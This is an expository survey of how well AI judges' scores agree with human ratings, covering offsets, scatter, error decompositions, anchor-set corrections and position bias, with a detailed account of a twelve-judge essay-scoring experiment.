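Two papers explain how they compared their judges with people. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, had a judge choose among three verdicts, then counted "Satisfied" as 1 and the other two as 0 for both the judge and the human labels. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect the norms of research integrity, compared two judges with the consensus of three people on 1,000 responses. GPT-5.5 agreed with the consensus on 90.8% of the 997 responses it validly judged, and Claude Opus 4.7 on 91.5% of 973.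 If missing verdicts count as errors, the order reverses, with about 90.5% for GPT-5.5 and 89.0% for Claude. Readers can calculate this only because *SciIntBench* reports how many valid verdicts each judge gave.

### Four validations of graded scores

*AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) tested whether language models give worse answers when a question mentions a disability. It compared three possible judges with human ratings of 1,200 answers and concluded that all three were reliable because their Spearman correlations exceeded 0.75. The judge chosen for the study had a correlation of 0.84. An appendix also reports a weighted kappa of 0.85, which a large offset would normally have lowered, but the paper does not report the mean difference between judge and human ratings or the typical error in points.

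The judge then scored pairs of answers from 1 to 10, and *AccessEval* counted how often the answer to the disability question scored at least 5% lower. This happened in 23% to 57% of pairs, depending on the model. A constant offset would mostly cancel out in this comparison, but scatter would not. If two answers both deserved an 8 and the judge's scores had random errors with a standard deviation of half a point, the second answer would score at least 5% lower about 28% of the time. The percentages are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scatter. *AccessEval* also found that mean scores fell significantly for every model, a result that does not depend on the 5% threshold.

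*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) reports its judge's errors in points but no correlation. The judge scored language models' reasoning about future events from 1 to 5 on each of five qualities, and people rated the same qualities for 170 predictions. The mean absolute difference between the judge's and people's ratings, which ignores whether the judge was too high or too low, ranged from 0.37 to 0.44 points.

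The mean absolute difference limits the offset, because the average offset can't exceed it. But a difference of 0.42 could come from a judge that always rates 0.42 too high, or from one with no offset and a lot of scatter. There is also no baseline. If people had given half the predictions a 3 and half a 4, a judge that always answered 3.5 would have had a mean absolute difference of 0.5, only slightly worse than the real judge's 0.42.

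*Judge's Verdict* (2025) combined two tests. A judge first had to reach a minimum Pearson correlation with human scores. Its average kappa then had to be within one standard deviation of the human average, 0.801. Kappa counts a score one grade too high as a disagreement, so a lenient judge can pass the first test and fail the second, though failing does not show that leniency is the cause.

*EgoIntent* (Pan, Wong and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest report. In this benchmark, models watch first-person videos and infer what the person is trying to do. The judge scored answers from 0 to 100, and three people rated 300 of the same answers. The table shows the results for the main judge.

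| Question | Spearman correlation | Mean absolute error | Average offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the person's immediate goal? | 0.76 | 11.1 | −1.0 |
| What role does this step play? | 0.72 | 12.5 | −1.1 |
| What will the person do next? | 0.67 | 15.6 | +1.0 |
| Overall | 0.78 | 9.8 | −0.4 |

The judge's scores typically differed from people's by about 10 points overall, but its average score was almost the same, so most of the error must come from scatter or conditional bias. This supports the paper's advice to use the judge for averages and leave ambiguous individual cases to people. The overall offset is small partly because the offsets for the three questions differ in sign and partly cancel. The table does not show whether the judge favours particular models, which would matter for close rankings such as that of the benchmark's two best models, which were only 2.4 points apart.

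### A checklist for reporting

Rao and Callison-Burch end with eleven recommendations. The following bear most directly on offset and scatter.

| What to report | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The confusion matrix, or at least precision and recall | Whether the judge is lenient or strict, and how many errors of each kind it makes |
| Accuracy together with kappa | Whether high accuracy merely reflects one label being very common; with phi, whether pass rates differ |
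| How the study treated abstentions, ties and invalid outputs, and how many there were | Whether leaving them out could hide an offset |
| Whether the figures describe single criteria, whole answers or an average | Whether offsets on different criteria could have cancelled out |

The first item gives the most information for the least effort. Judge A wrongly passed 22 answers and wrongly failed 2, so its offset is 20 answers in 100. Judge B wrongly passed 12 and wrongly failed 12, so its pass rate is correct even though it misjudged 24 answers.

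The checklist is less useful for graded scores because it does not include the mean difference between judge and human scores. It recommends weighted kappa for ratings from 1 to 5 and lists Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations as potentially useful for continuous scores. Studies could fill this gap by reporting five numbers: the mean and standard deviation of the judge's scores, the mean and standard deviation of the human ratings, and the Pearson correlation between them. Readers could use these to calculate every term in Murphy's 1988 formula and in the numerical version of Yates's split.

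## An experiment with twelve judges grading the same essays

Almost all of these numbers come from a large essay-grading experiment that Sunkavalli reported in August 2026. Twelve AI judges scored the same student essays three times each, and Sunkavalli compared their scores with human scores. Sunkavalli set the hypotheses and the rules for testing them before collecting any scores, but the only evidence of the date is Sunkavalli's own records.

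The main set is 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, the exam that most Brazilian universities use for admission. Raters give each essay 0 to 200 points on each of five skills, in steps of 40, so the total runs from 0 to 1,000. The essays come from an enlarged version of *Essay-BR* (Marinho, Anchiêta and Moura, 2021), a collection drawn from two websites that publish students' practice essays with experts' scores. The second set is 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a 2012 competition in automated scoring. Two trained raters independently scored each one.

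Six of the judges were versions of Anthropic's Claude, three were Amazon's Nova models, two were Meta's Llama models and one was Qwen3 32B. For each set of essays, all the judges received the same scoring guide and returned only scores, without reasoning first. Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable partway through, so only eleven judges scored the English essays. The experiment took about 110,000 model calls and cost about $460.

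### Similar correlations, different offsets

The table shows the results for the Portuguese essays, using each judge's average over three runs. The root-mean-square error is the square root of the mean squared error, so it is in points. The last two columns are calculated from Sunkavalli's figures. Skill is measured here against giving every essay the average human score. Calculating it requires the standard deviation of the human scores, which is about 180 points, since Sunkavalli equates 133 points with 0.74 standard deviations.

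| Judge | Average offset | Pearson correlation | Root-mean-square error | Offset's share of squared error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 183 | 3% | −0.03 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 165 | 2% | 0.16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | 165 | 6% | 0.16 |
| Qwen3 32B | −55 | 0.49 | 166 | 11% | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 170 | 11% | 0.11 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | 0.51 | 167 | 14% | 0.14 |
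| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | 0.51 | 186 | 29% | −0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | 0.55 | 204 | 39% | −0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 | 210 | 43% | −0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 216 | 46% | −0.44 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 216 | 47% | −0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 243 | 60% | −0.82 |

The judges' correlations with human scores all lie between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average offsets span 219 points. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have the same correlation, but their average scores are 149 points apart. Seven of the twelve judges would have been more accurate if they had given every essay the average human score.

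Six judges had average offsets larger than 100 points. When the exam's first two markers differ by more than that in total, the essay goes to a third marker, according to *Redação no Enem 2018* (2018), the official guide for candidates.

Testing organisations commonly check both correlation and offset before using automated scores. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023), a memo from the US testing organisation ETS, describes the customary thresholds. The correlation or weighted kappa should be at least 0.70, and the mean scores should differ by less than 0.15 standard deviations, which is 27 points in this experiment. No judge meets the threshold for correlation or kappa, and only Nova 2 Lite meets the one for mean scores.

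On the English essays, every judge was harsher than the trained raters. The next table gives offsets from the two raters' mean score, as a percentage of the score range.

| English essay set | Harshest judge | Least harsh judge | Spread of the judges | Gap between the two trained raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | −42.3% | −9.3% | 33.0% | 0.7% |
| Set 2 | −26.7% | −4.4% | 22.3% | 0.8% |
| Set 7 | −38.9% | −23.9% | 15.0% | 0.8% |
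| Set 8 | −24.5% | −1.1% | 23.4% | 1.0% |

The highest and lowest average scores among eleven judges will usually be further apart than the average scores of two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The standard deviation of the judges' average scores was still 8 to 15 times that of the trained raters'.

### The split for three judges

Murphy's 1988 formula splits the rest of the error into conditional bias and residual error. The figures below are in squared points and are approximate because they use rounded correlations.

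| Part of the error | Claude Opus 4.6 | Nova 2 Lite | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average offset, squared | 21,600 | 500 | 900 |
| Conditional bias | 2,800 | 2,400 | 8,300 |
| Residual error | 22,200 | 24,300 | 24,300 |
| Mean squared error | 46,700 | 27,200 | 33,500 |

Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest correlation of the twelve, so it would be the most accurate judge after the best linear correction. Its root-mean-square error would fall from 216 to about 149, while Nova 2 Lite's would fall only from 165 to 156. Opus 4.6 is therefore the better choice if the scores will be corrected, and Nova 2 Lite is better if they will be used as they are.

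Llama 3.3 70B has a small offset but is still slightly less accurate than the baseline. With a correlation of 0.5, its scores should vary only about half as much as the human scores, but they vary about as much. The excess variation cancels out its potential skill of 0.25.

### Offset and scatter in the variance shares

Since every judge scored every Portuguese essay three times, Sunkavalli could divide the variance of all the scores by source.

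| Source of variance | Share | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Essay | 56.7% | Differences between essays on which the judges agree |
| Judge | 16.7% | Offset |
| Judge by essay | 14.3% | Mostly scatter: a judge's lasting disagreements with the others over particular essays |
| Repeats | 7.8% | Scatter: repeat variation |
| Essay question | 3.5% | Differences between questions on which the judges agree |
| Judge by essay question | 1.0% | Offset that changes with the question |

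The judge-by-essay share is not purely scatter, because it also includes differences in how widely the judges spread their scores.

This analysis does not use the human scores, so it cannot detect errors common to all the judges. The twelve judges scored 88 points too low on average, but the judge share reflects only how far each judge was from that average. Similarly, if all twelve overrate the same essay, the error counts towards the essay share.

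Shared variation accounts for most of the scatter around the human scores. One judge's averaged scores have a variance of about 18,900 squared points across essays. At the average correlation of about 0.515, about 13,900 of this is scatter around the human scores. Sources specific to one judge, including the repeat variation left after averaging three runs, account for only about 4,300. The other two-thirds of the scatter must come from mistakes the judges share or from noise in the human scores.

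A study of 761 psychology assignments from three British universities supports the same conclusion. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to mark the work. All three models erred in the same direction on 63% of the test assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. Averaging the three models' marks was no more accurate than using the best single model. Noise in the human marks could also explain part of this pattern, because it affects all three models' apparent errors in the same way.

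### Why averaging repeats did not help

Sunkavalli correctly predicted that repeated scoring would make judges consistent. For nine of the twelve judges, at least 80% of the variance in scores from a single run came from the essays rather than from chance. The other three needed two runs to reach that level.

Temperature controls how much randomness a model uses when it writes, and Sunkavalli had set it to 0.7. Comparing this with a setting of 0 suggested that temperature caused between 38% and 100% of the repeat variation, depending on the judge. But the average offsets changed by no more than 9 points.

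Repeated runs could not improve accuracy much because variation between them was a small part of the error. The mean squared error of a single run, averaged over the twelve judges, is about 38,300, as calculated from Sunkavalli's figures. Unlimited repeats would remove about 1,900 of this, or 5%, whereas removing each judge's average offset would remove about 30%.

Sunkavalli had also predicted that judges would come as close to a trained rater as a second trained rater does. On the English essays, the best judge did so on only one of the four sets, where its root-mean-square error was 2.63 points, compared with 2.74 between the two raters. On set 7, the best judge's error was 3.54, almost twice the 1.88 between the raters.

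### Errors at a pass mark

Sunkavalli next examined what would happen if a school used the scores to pass or fail students. This analysis, like the tests of corrections below, was not in the original plan, so Sunkavalli labels it exploratory.

With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the Portuguese essays and wrongly passed 1%. Sunkavalli then corrected its scores with an *anchor set*, a sample of essays with human scores. Subtracting the average offset in 100 anchor essays cut the wrongly failed share to 10% but raised the wrongly passed share to 16%, so the judge still misclassified 26% of the essays. Sunkavalli concluded that none of the judges was fit to make pass-fail decisions unaided.

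Removing the average offset did not make the pass rate correct. Nova Lite's pass rate was 55 percentage points too low before the correction and 6 points too high afterwards. A pass rate depends on how many scores lie on each side of the pass mark, which the mean does not determine. A different correction gave the judge's scores the same distribution as the human scores. The judge then wrongly failed 14% of essays and wrongly passed 14%, so its pass rate was correct, but it misclassified slightly more essays than it did with only the offset removed.

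The choice of 600 probably makes the uncorrected result look worse, because any essay with a human score of exactly 600 fails if the judge is even slightly harsher. Marinho and colleagues found that 600 was the most common total in the first release of the essay collection, given to 13% of essays.

The English essays gave similar results. On set 1, with a pass mark of 4 out of 6 and the second trained rater's scores as the standard, uncorrected judges wrongly failed between 11% and 86% of all essays, with a median of 66%. The first trained rater wrongly failed 4%.

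### How many anchor essays a correction needs

To measure how corrections affect accuracy, Sunkavalli estimated them on randomly chosen anchor essays and tested them on 400 others, repeating this 200 times. The table shows the root-mean-square error on the Portuguese essays, averaged over the judges.

| Correction | Anchor essays | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Subtract the average offset | 10 | 167 |
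| Subtract the average offset | 30 | 162 |
| Subtract the average offset | 100 | 160 |
| Linear correction | 100 | 154 |
| Match the distribution of human scores | 100 | 178 |

Ten essays gave most of the improvement, and going from 30 to 100 added little. The scatter in a judge's errors explains this. After its offset is removed, a typical judge's errors still have a standard deviation of about 160 points, so an offset estimated from n essays is uncertain by about 160/√n. That is 51 points with 10 essays, 29 with 30 and 16 with 100. Combining the scatter with this uncertainty (√(160² + 51²) for 10 essays) gives errors of 168, 163 and 161 points, close to what Sunkavalli found.

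By the same arithmetic, correcting Nova 2 Lite's scores with an offset estimated from 10 essays would usually add more error than it removed, because the judge's true offset was only 23 points. The correction would need about 50 anchor essays to break even.

The last two rows of the table also agree with Murphy's formula. With a correlation of 0.515, the best linear correction should leave an error of 180 × √(1 − 0.515²), or 154. If the scores instead vary as much as the human ones, the formula gives 180 × √(2 − 2 × 0.515), or 177. Sunkavalli attributes the poor result of matching the distribution to overfitting, but the formula predicts almost the same error even with unlimited anchor essays. The method restores the high and low scores that the judge had avoided, but with a correlation this low, it gives many of them to the wrong essays.

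Corsi and colleagues found the same conflict on a scale of 0 to 100. Adding 3.9 points to every Claude mark reduced the average miss from 7.39 to 6.71 points. Stretching the marks instead to match the human mean and standard deviation increased it to 7.58. But the stretched marks had the highest weighted kappa, at 0.49, compared with 0.46 after adding points and 0.39 without correction. A developer who chose by kappa alone would therefore pick the stretch, even though it increased the average miss.

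### Correction and the ranking of judges

Sunkavalli also tested whether offsets lead people to choose the wrong judge. Sunkavalli estimated the offsets on half the essays, subtracted them from the scores of the other half, and ranked the judges by quadratic weighted kappa before and after the subtraction. This measure counts a disagreement more heavily the further apart the two scores are, so an offset usually lowers it.

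Sixteen of the 66 pairs of judges changed places in the ranking. The largest change involved a kappa difference of 0.029, but chance alone could produce a change of up to 0.107 somewhere among the 66 pairs. The test therefore did not show that correcting offsets changes which judge is best.

This result is reassuring for people who choose judges by agreement and correct them later, but the test could detect only large changes. The judges' kappas on the full set of essays ranged from 0.18 to 0.38, so a change of 0.107 would be about half of that range. The result also applies only to kappa. When the judges are ranked by squared error, Opus 4.6 ties for tenth place before correction and would come first after the best linear correction, although the corrected judges would differ by only about 10 points.

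### When the model changes

Developers often replace a judge with a newer version of the same model. Sunkavalli compared five such pairs on the Portuguese essays.

| Change of model | Change in average score | Pearson correlation | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 to 0.51 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 to 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 to 0.56 | 0.36 to 0.35 |
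| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 to 0.53 | 0.38 to 0.38 |

All five changes in average score were larger than chance would explain. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two years, its students' average score would have fallen by 133 points even if their writing was just as good.

Sunkavalli had predicted that such shifts would change the offset but not kappa. However, kappa changed by more than chance would explain in four of the five cases, and the fifth, the change of Llama model, was inconclusive. Someone tracking kappa could therefore have noticed most of the changes. Correlation would have given little warning, because it never moved by more than 0.03, and it rose slightly when Sonnet's scores fell by 133 points.

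Having both versions score the same anchor essays is a more direct check. In Sunkavalli's simulations, 20 essays were enough to detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift between the Opus versions took about 100 essays. Tracking kappa on 20 essays detected the large Sonnet shift 77% of the time, but would not have shown whether scores had gone up or down.

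Anchor essays can also remove the false decline. When Sunkavalli corrected each Sonnet version using 100 anchor essays, the average difference between them fell from 133 points to 0.1. In a single use, the remaining difference would usually be within 13 points.

### How far the results apply

The collection of Portuguese essays gives one set of human scores per essay and does not identify the raters, so nobody can check whether the websites scored generously. Sunkavalli points out that this affects only the position of zero. The judges' order and the 219 points between them would be the same with any other reference level.

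But the position of zero does determine how much of each judge's error comes from its offset. If the websites' raters were 88 points too generous, the average judge would be exactly right, Opus 4.6 would be 59 points too low, and Nova 2 Lite would be 65 points too high. Opus 4.6 would then be the more accurate of the two even without correction. Every judge was also harsh on the English essays, which have a better reference, but this doesn't establish the size of the offsets in Portuguese.

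Errors in the human scores also complicate the evidence for conditional bias. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below them. But some essays with very low human scores deserved more, because the rater happened to score them too harshly. A perfect judge would give these essays higher scores than the rater did and so would appear to overrate weak work, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

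The English essays allowed a fairer test because Sunkavalli could group them by the first rater's score and measure the judges' offsets from the second rater's. On sets 1 and 7, all eleven judges still scored weak essays more generously than strong ones. Set 2 showed no such pattern, and set 8 showed the reverse. So whether adding a constant is enough to correct a judge's scores depends on the task.

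Offsets can also change with the instructions. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese scoring guide, the order of the judges from lenient to harsh barely changed, with a Kendall correlation of 0.89. The same test in English gave only 0.56, so about one in five pairs of judges switched order. Asking for a single overall score on the Portuguese essays, instead of five separate ones, moved some judges' offsets by more than 100 points.

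Other studies have found equally large effects. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026), Llama 3.1 70B scored English essays 0.39 points too low on a scale of 1 to 6 when it had only brief instructions. With the full scoring guide, the offset was 0.05 points. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, given the same neutral instructions for two computer-science exams, was 1.65 points too harsh on one and 1.23 points too lenient on the other.

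A judge's offset on one task is a poor guide to its offset on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the harshest judge of the English essays in Sunkavalli's experiment, scoring them an average of 31% of the score range below the trained raters. In *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, a test by a company that sells automated marking, Fox, Samra and Jung (2026) found the same model among the most neutral judges of English essays by British 16-year-olds. *Judging the Judges*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a language model about as severe as a human expert.

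Sunkavalli's judges are older than today's leading models, and none came from OpenAI or Google. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, tested 22 mostly newer models on English essays scored from 1 to 6. Among the 18 models whose weights are public, offsets ran from −0.49 to +0.28 points, a spread of 15% of the scoring range. This matches the lowest figure in Sunkavalli's English results. Twelve of the 18 were harsher than the human raters.

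All 18 also bunched their scores in the middle. Kimi-K2.6 did this as much as the others, but its average offset of only −0.01 did not show it.

The strongest model tested, Claude Fable 5.1, had a weighted kappa of 0.748, about the same as the 0.745 between two human raters. But it scored only 50 essays, so its true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.85. Even if its kappa were known to be exactly 0.75, its offset would still be uncertain. On essays like these, a judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the human scores and varied as much as the human scores could reach that kappa while scoring about half a point too low on average.

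## Other experiments: image judges, small judges and repeated runs

Judges of images can show the same mismatch between correlation and error as judges of essays. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) had three models score 5,717 answers to questions about images such as photographs, charts and web pages. One person had rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the models used the same scale. The last five rows of the table give the numerical version of Yates's split, calculated from the reported figures.

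| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | LLaVA-Critic 7B | Phi-4 15B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.459 | 0.402 | 0.303 |
| Mean absolute error | 1.122 | 1.031 | 1.005 |
| Average offset | −0.05 | +0.38 | +0.08 |
| Slope | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Average offset, squared | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Error from the slope | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Scatter | 2.05 | 1.21 | 1.05 |
| Mean squared error | 2.34 | 1.98 | 1.96 |

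Gemini has the highest correlation with human ratings but the largest error, while Phi-4 has the lowest correlation and the smallest error. Gemini's scores vary more than the other judges' scores, which gives it the steepest slope but almost twice Phi-4's scatter. The best linear correction would give Gemini the lower mean squared error, 1.28 compared with 1.48 for Phi-4.

None of the uncorrected judges was much use for absolute scores. Giving every answer the average human rating would produce a mean squared error of 1.62, lower than any judge's. Giving every answer a 4, the most common rating, would match the human rating on 31% of answers, while the judges matched it on 32% to 34%.

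### A small offset that hides large ones

Gemini and Phi-4 have average offsets close to zero, but only because errors at the two ends of the scale cancel out.

| Human rating | Answers | Offset of Gemini | Offset of LLaVA-Critic | Offset of Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 641 | +0.89 | +1.73 | +1.98 |
| 2 | 707 | +0.43 | +1.21 | +1.13 |
| 3 | 1,263 | +0.23 | +0.79 | +0.34 |
| 4 | 1,791 | −0.15 | +0.10 | −0.35 |
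| 5 | 1,314 | −0.87 | −0.74 | −1.04 |

Phi-4 gave the worst answers an average of 2.98 and the best 3.96, so it shrank a difference of four points to about one. If people rated all of a weak model's answers 2 and all of a strong model's answers 5, we would expect Phi-4 to give averages of about 3.1 and 4.0. The strong model would still win, but its lead would shrink from three points to about 0.9.

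Only one person rated each answer, so part of this pattern may be regression to the mean, as in the essay experiment.

### Prediction intervals

Kumar and colleagues also calculated how uncertain each score was, using a method called *conformal prediction*. It turns a single score into a range that should contain the human rating a chosen share of the time, here 90%. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

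1. Take a sample of answers that have both a judge's output and a human rating.
2. Fit a model that predicts the human rating from the judge's output. Kumar and colleagues used the probabilities that the judge assigned to each score from 1 to 5.
3. Find the margin of error that covers 90% of the predictions on labelled answers.
4. Put this margin around the prediction for each new answer.

If the margin is 1.5 points, a prediction of 3.2 becomes an interval from 1.7 to 4.7. The researchers' preferred method is more elaborate and lets the interval's width differ between answers. The 90% coverage holds on average, provided the new answers resemble the labelled ones.

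The intervals were wide, averaging 2.85 points for Gemini, 3.05 for LLaVA-Critic and 3.13 for Phi-4 on a scale where the widest possible interval is 4 points. Their width also varied by task, and the table shows LLaVA-Critic's results for four of the 14 tasks.

| Task | Pearson correlation | Average width | Share of the scale | Ranking–scoring gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AesBench (how good an image looks) | 0.402 | 2.08 | 52% | −0.08 |
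| WIT (general knowledge) | 0.164 | 2.38 | 60% | −0.24 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 0.507 | 3.08 | 77% | +0.28 |
| InfographicsVQA (infographics) | 0.411 | 3.50 | 88% | +0.29 |

The paper's abstract gives lower shares, about 40% to 70%, because it divides by 5, the number of possible scores, instead of 4, the difference between the highest and lowest scores.

The last column is a measure that Kumar and colleagues introduced:

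ranking–scoring gap = |r| − (1 − width/4)

A high value means that the judge's scores correlate fairly well with human ratings but leave a wide range of possible ratings for each answer. ChartQA had the highest correlation of all 14 tasks but also one of the wider intervals. The researchers conclude that the judge can rank answers about charts but cannot give them reliable absolute scores, and they recommend direct comparisons for such tasks.

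The spread of the human ratings may explain part of this gap. By Murphy's formula, the residual error is (1 − r²) times the variance of the ratings. If the standard deviation of the ratings is twice as large on one task as on another, the same correlation gives intervals roughly twice as wide. This could be why AesBench and InfographicsVQA have very different interval widths despite almost equal correlations.

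The interval width also doesn't reflect a judge's average offset. Step 2 fits the predictions to human ratings, so if a judge scored every answer a point higher, the fitted model would correct for the change. This is why Gemini could have both the narrowest intervals and the largest raw error. Like a high correlation, a narrow interval shows that the judge's output is informative after correction.

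LLaVA-Critic did far better on Polaris, a set of 8,726 image captions, each rated by several people. Its correlation was 0.906, its average offset was −0.06 and its average interval was 0.68 points wide. Polaris has an easier task and less noisy ratings, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the better results.

### Lenient judges and strict judges

Two small judges that run on a local computer had large offsets as well as low correlations. For *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) collected 300 answers from a version of GPT-2, a very small language model, and nine people rated each answer from 0 to 100. Each AI judge scored every answer three times.

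| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average offset | +23.0 | +9.5 |
| Mean absolute error | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Answers given the same score on all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |

We can calculate how much of the error came from leniency using the offset and the mean absolute error. The offset is the average amount of overscoring minus the average amount of underscoring, and the mean absolute error is the sum of the two. Llama's overscoring averaged 25.4 points and its underscoring averaged 2.3, so 92% of its total error came from scores that were too high. For Qwen, the share was 76%.

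Noise in the human ratings can't explain much of this, because the nine raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with each other. But the test used answers from only one weak model. A judge that bunches its scores near the middle of the scale would look lenient on such answers and might look strict on good ones.

Among 16 AI judges of AI-generated video, how severely a judge rated errors on average had little to do with how well its ratings correlated with human ratings. In *Each Judge Its Own Yardstick*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked the judges to rate the severity of physics errors, such as objects passing through each other. They gave each judge its own list of error types, refined the list until the judge's ratings tracked human ratings better, and then tested the judges on 100 new videos. When they split the judges into two groups of eight by average severity rating,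 both groups had almost the same average Spearman correlation with human ratings. Within one group, correlations ranged from 0.163 to 0.422.

The paper calls judges that assigned low severity "strict". Most people would call them lenient, but swapping the names doesn't affect the result. More importantly, Cao and colleagues compared each judge's average severity only with that of the other judges. The study therefore shows that severity and correlation can vary separately, but not which judges were too harsh by human standards. With 16 judges, it could also have missed a modest relationship between severity and correlation.

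### A correlation that registers offsets

The *intraclass correlation* in its absolute-agreement form falls when a judge scores too high or too low. For one judge and one set of human ratings, it is approximately

2·r·s_f·s_o / (s_f² + s_o² + offset²)

The offset appears only in the denominator, so any offset lowers a positive result. A difference between the two standard deviations lowers it too. The full formula includes the offset through a term for the variation between the raters' mean scores. Another form of intraclass correlation, which measures consistency, omits this term.

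The lenient judge in the first section, which scores every answer one point too high, has an intraclass correlation of 0.95. If it scored every answer three points too high, the intraclass correlation would be 0.67. The Pearson correlation is 1 in both cases.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to test whether the choice of scale affects agreement. Twelve people and six models scored 150 items from six benchmarks on three scales, with fractions allowed. The intraclass correlation between the people's average scores and the models' was 0.853 on a scale of 0 to 5, 0.805 on 0 to 10 and 0.840 on 0 to 100. The researchers recommend 0 to 5, but the differences are small for 150 items, and 0 to 10 did best on the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench.

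Intraclass correlation combines offset, spread and scatter in one number, so a value of 0.67 could come from a judge with perfect correlation and a three-point offset or from one with no offset and a lot of scatter. Like other correlations, it also depends on how much the items vary. On the 0 to 5 scale, the mean absolute error was about 10% of the range both for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing and for judging summaries, but the intraclass correlation was 0.905 for the sentences and 0.582 for the summaries. Li and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both intraclass correlation and mean absolute error.

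### How much scores change between runs

Tiwari's two judges gave almost the same scores on every run. Their typical standard deviations were 0.28 and 0.40 points on a 100-point scale, far smaller than their offsets.

Scores of longer work vary more between runs, but this variation can still be a small part of the error. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model marked 435 handwritten exams out of 40 points, four times each. Almost half the students got the same total every time, and the average standard deviation between runs was 0.52 points. The mean absolute error against human marks was between 1.88 and 2.01 points on each run, so averaging any number of runs would leave most of the error.

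Judges can score consistently across runs and still differ from each other in their average scores. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) had three models score 996 short answers from 0 to 4, three times each. The intraclass correlation between runs was at least 0.935 for every model, but the models' mean scores ranged from 1.99 to 2.16. At most one of these means can equal the mean human raters would give.

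Choices between two similar answers are less stable. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to choose between the same pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the choices differed from the judge's majority choice. For most questions the figure was much lower, but for one it reached 56%. Yagubyan selected answers of similar quality, which makes changes more likely. The order of the answers also varied between repeats, so some changes may be due to position rather than chance.

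On average, it took a majority vote over 11 repeats to match the 50-repeat verdict with 95% probability. As Sunkavalli put it after the essay experiment, "replication sharpens a biased estimate", and even the 50-repeat verdict comes only from the judge and may differ from people's.

Variation between repeated runs matters less for overall scores than for single verdicts. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran an unchanged judge on the same Arena-Hard answers. The outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts, but the overall score moved by only about a point because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. Asking the judge for a verdict without an explanation lowered the overall score by 4.09 points. More runs would give a more precise score for each set of instructions but would not show which score was closer to human opinion.

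### Repeatable judges with position bias

*Position bias* is a tendency to prefer the first answer, or the second, because of its position. A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable, but its choices would not depend on the quality of the answers.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) looked for milder cases in about 541,000 judgments by 21 judges from nine providers. They set the temperature to 0 and measured repeatability with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect. They measured position bias as how far the share of comparisons won by the answer in one position was from 50%. The table shows the results for five of the judges on MT-Bench.

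| Judge | Repeatability | Position bias | Verdicts that change when the order is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% |

The two most repeatable judges had the strongest position bias of all 21. MiniMax M2.7 changed its verdict about as often as Qwen when the answer order was reversed, but its changes favoured neither position overall. Some of these changes would probably have occurred even without the reversal, since MiniMax M2.7 was also one of the least repeatable judges. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), MiniMax M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts on a different benchmark when the order was reversed.

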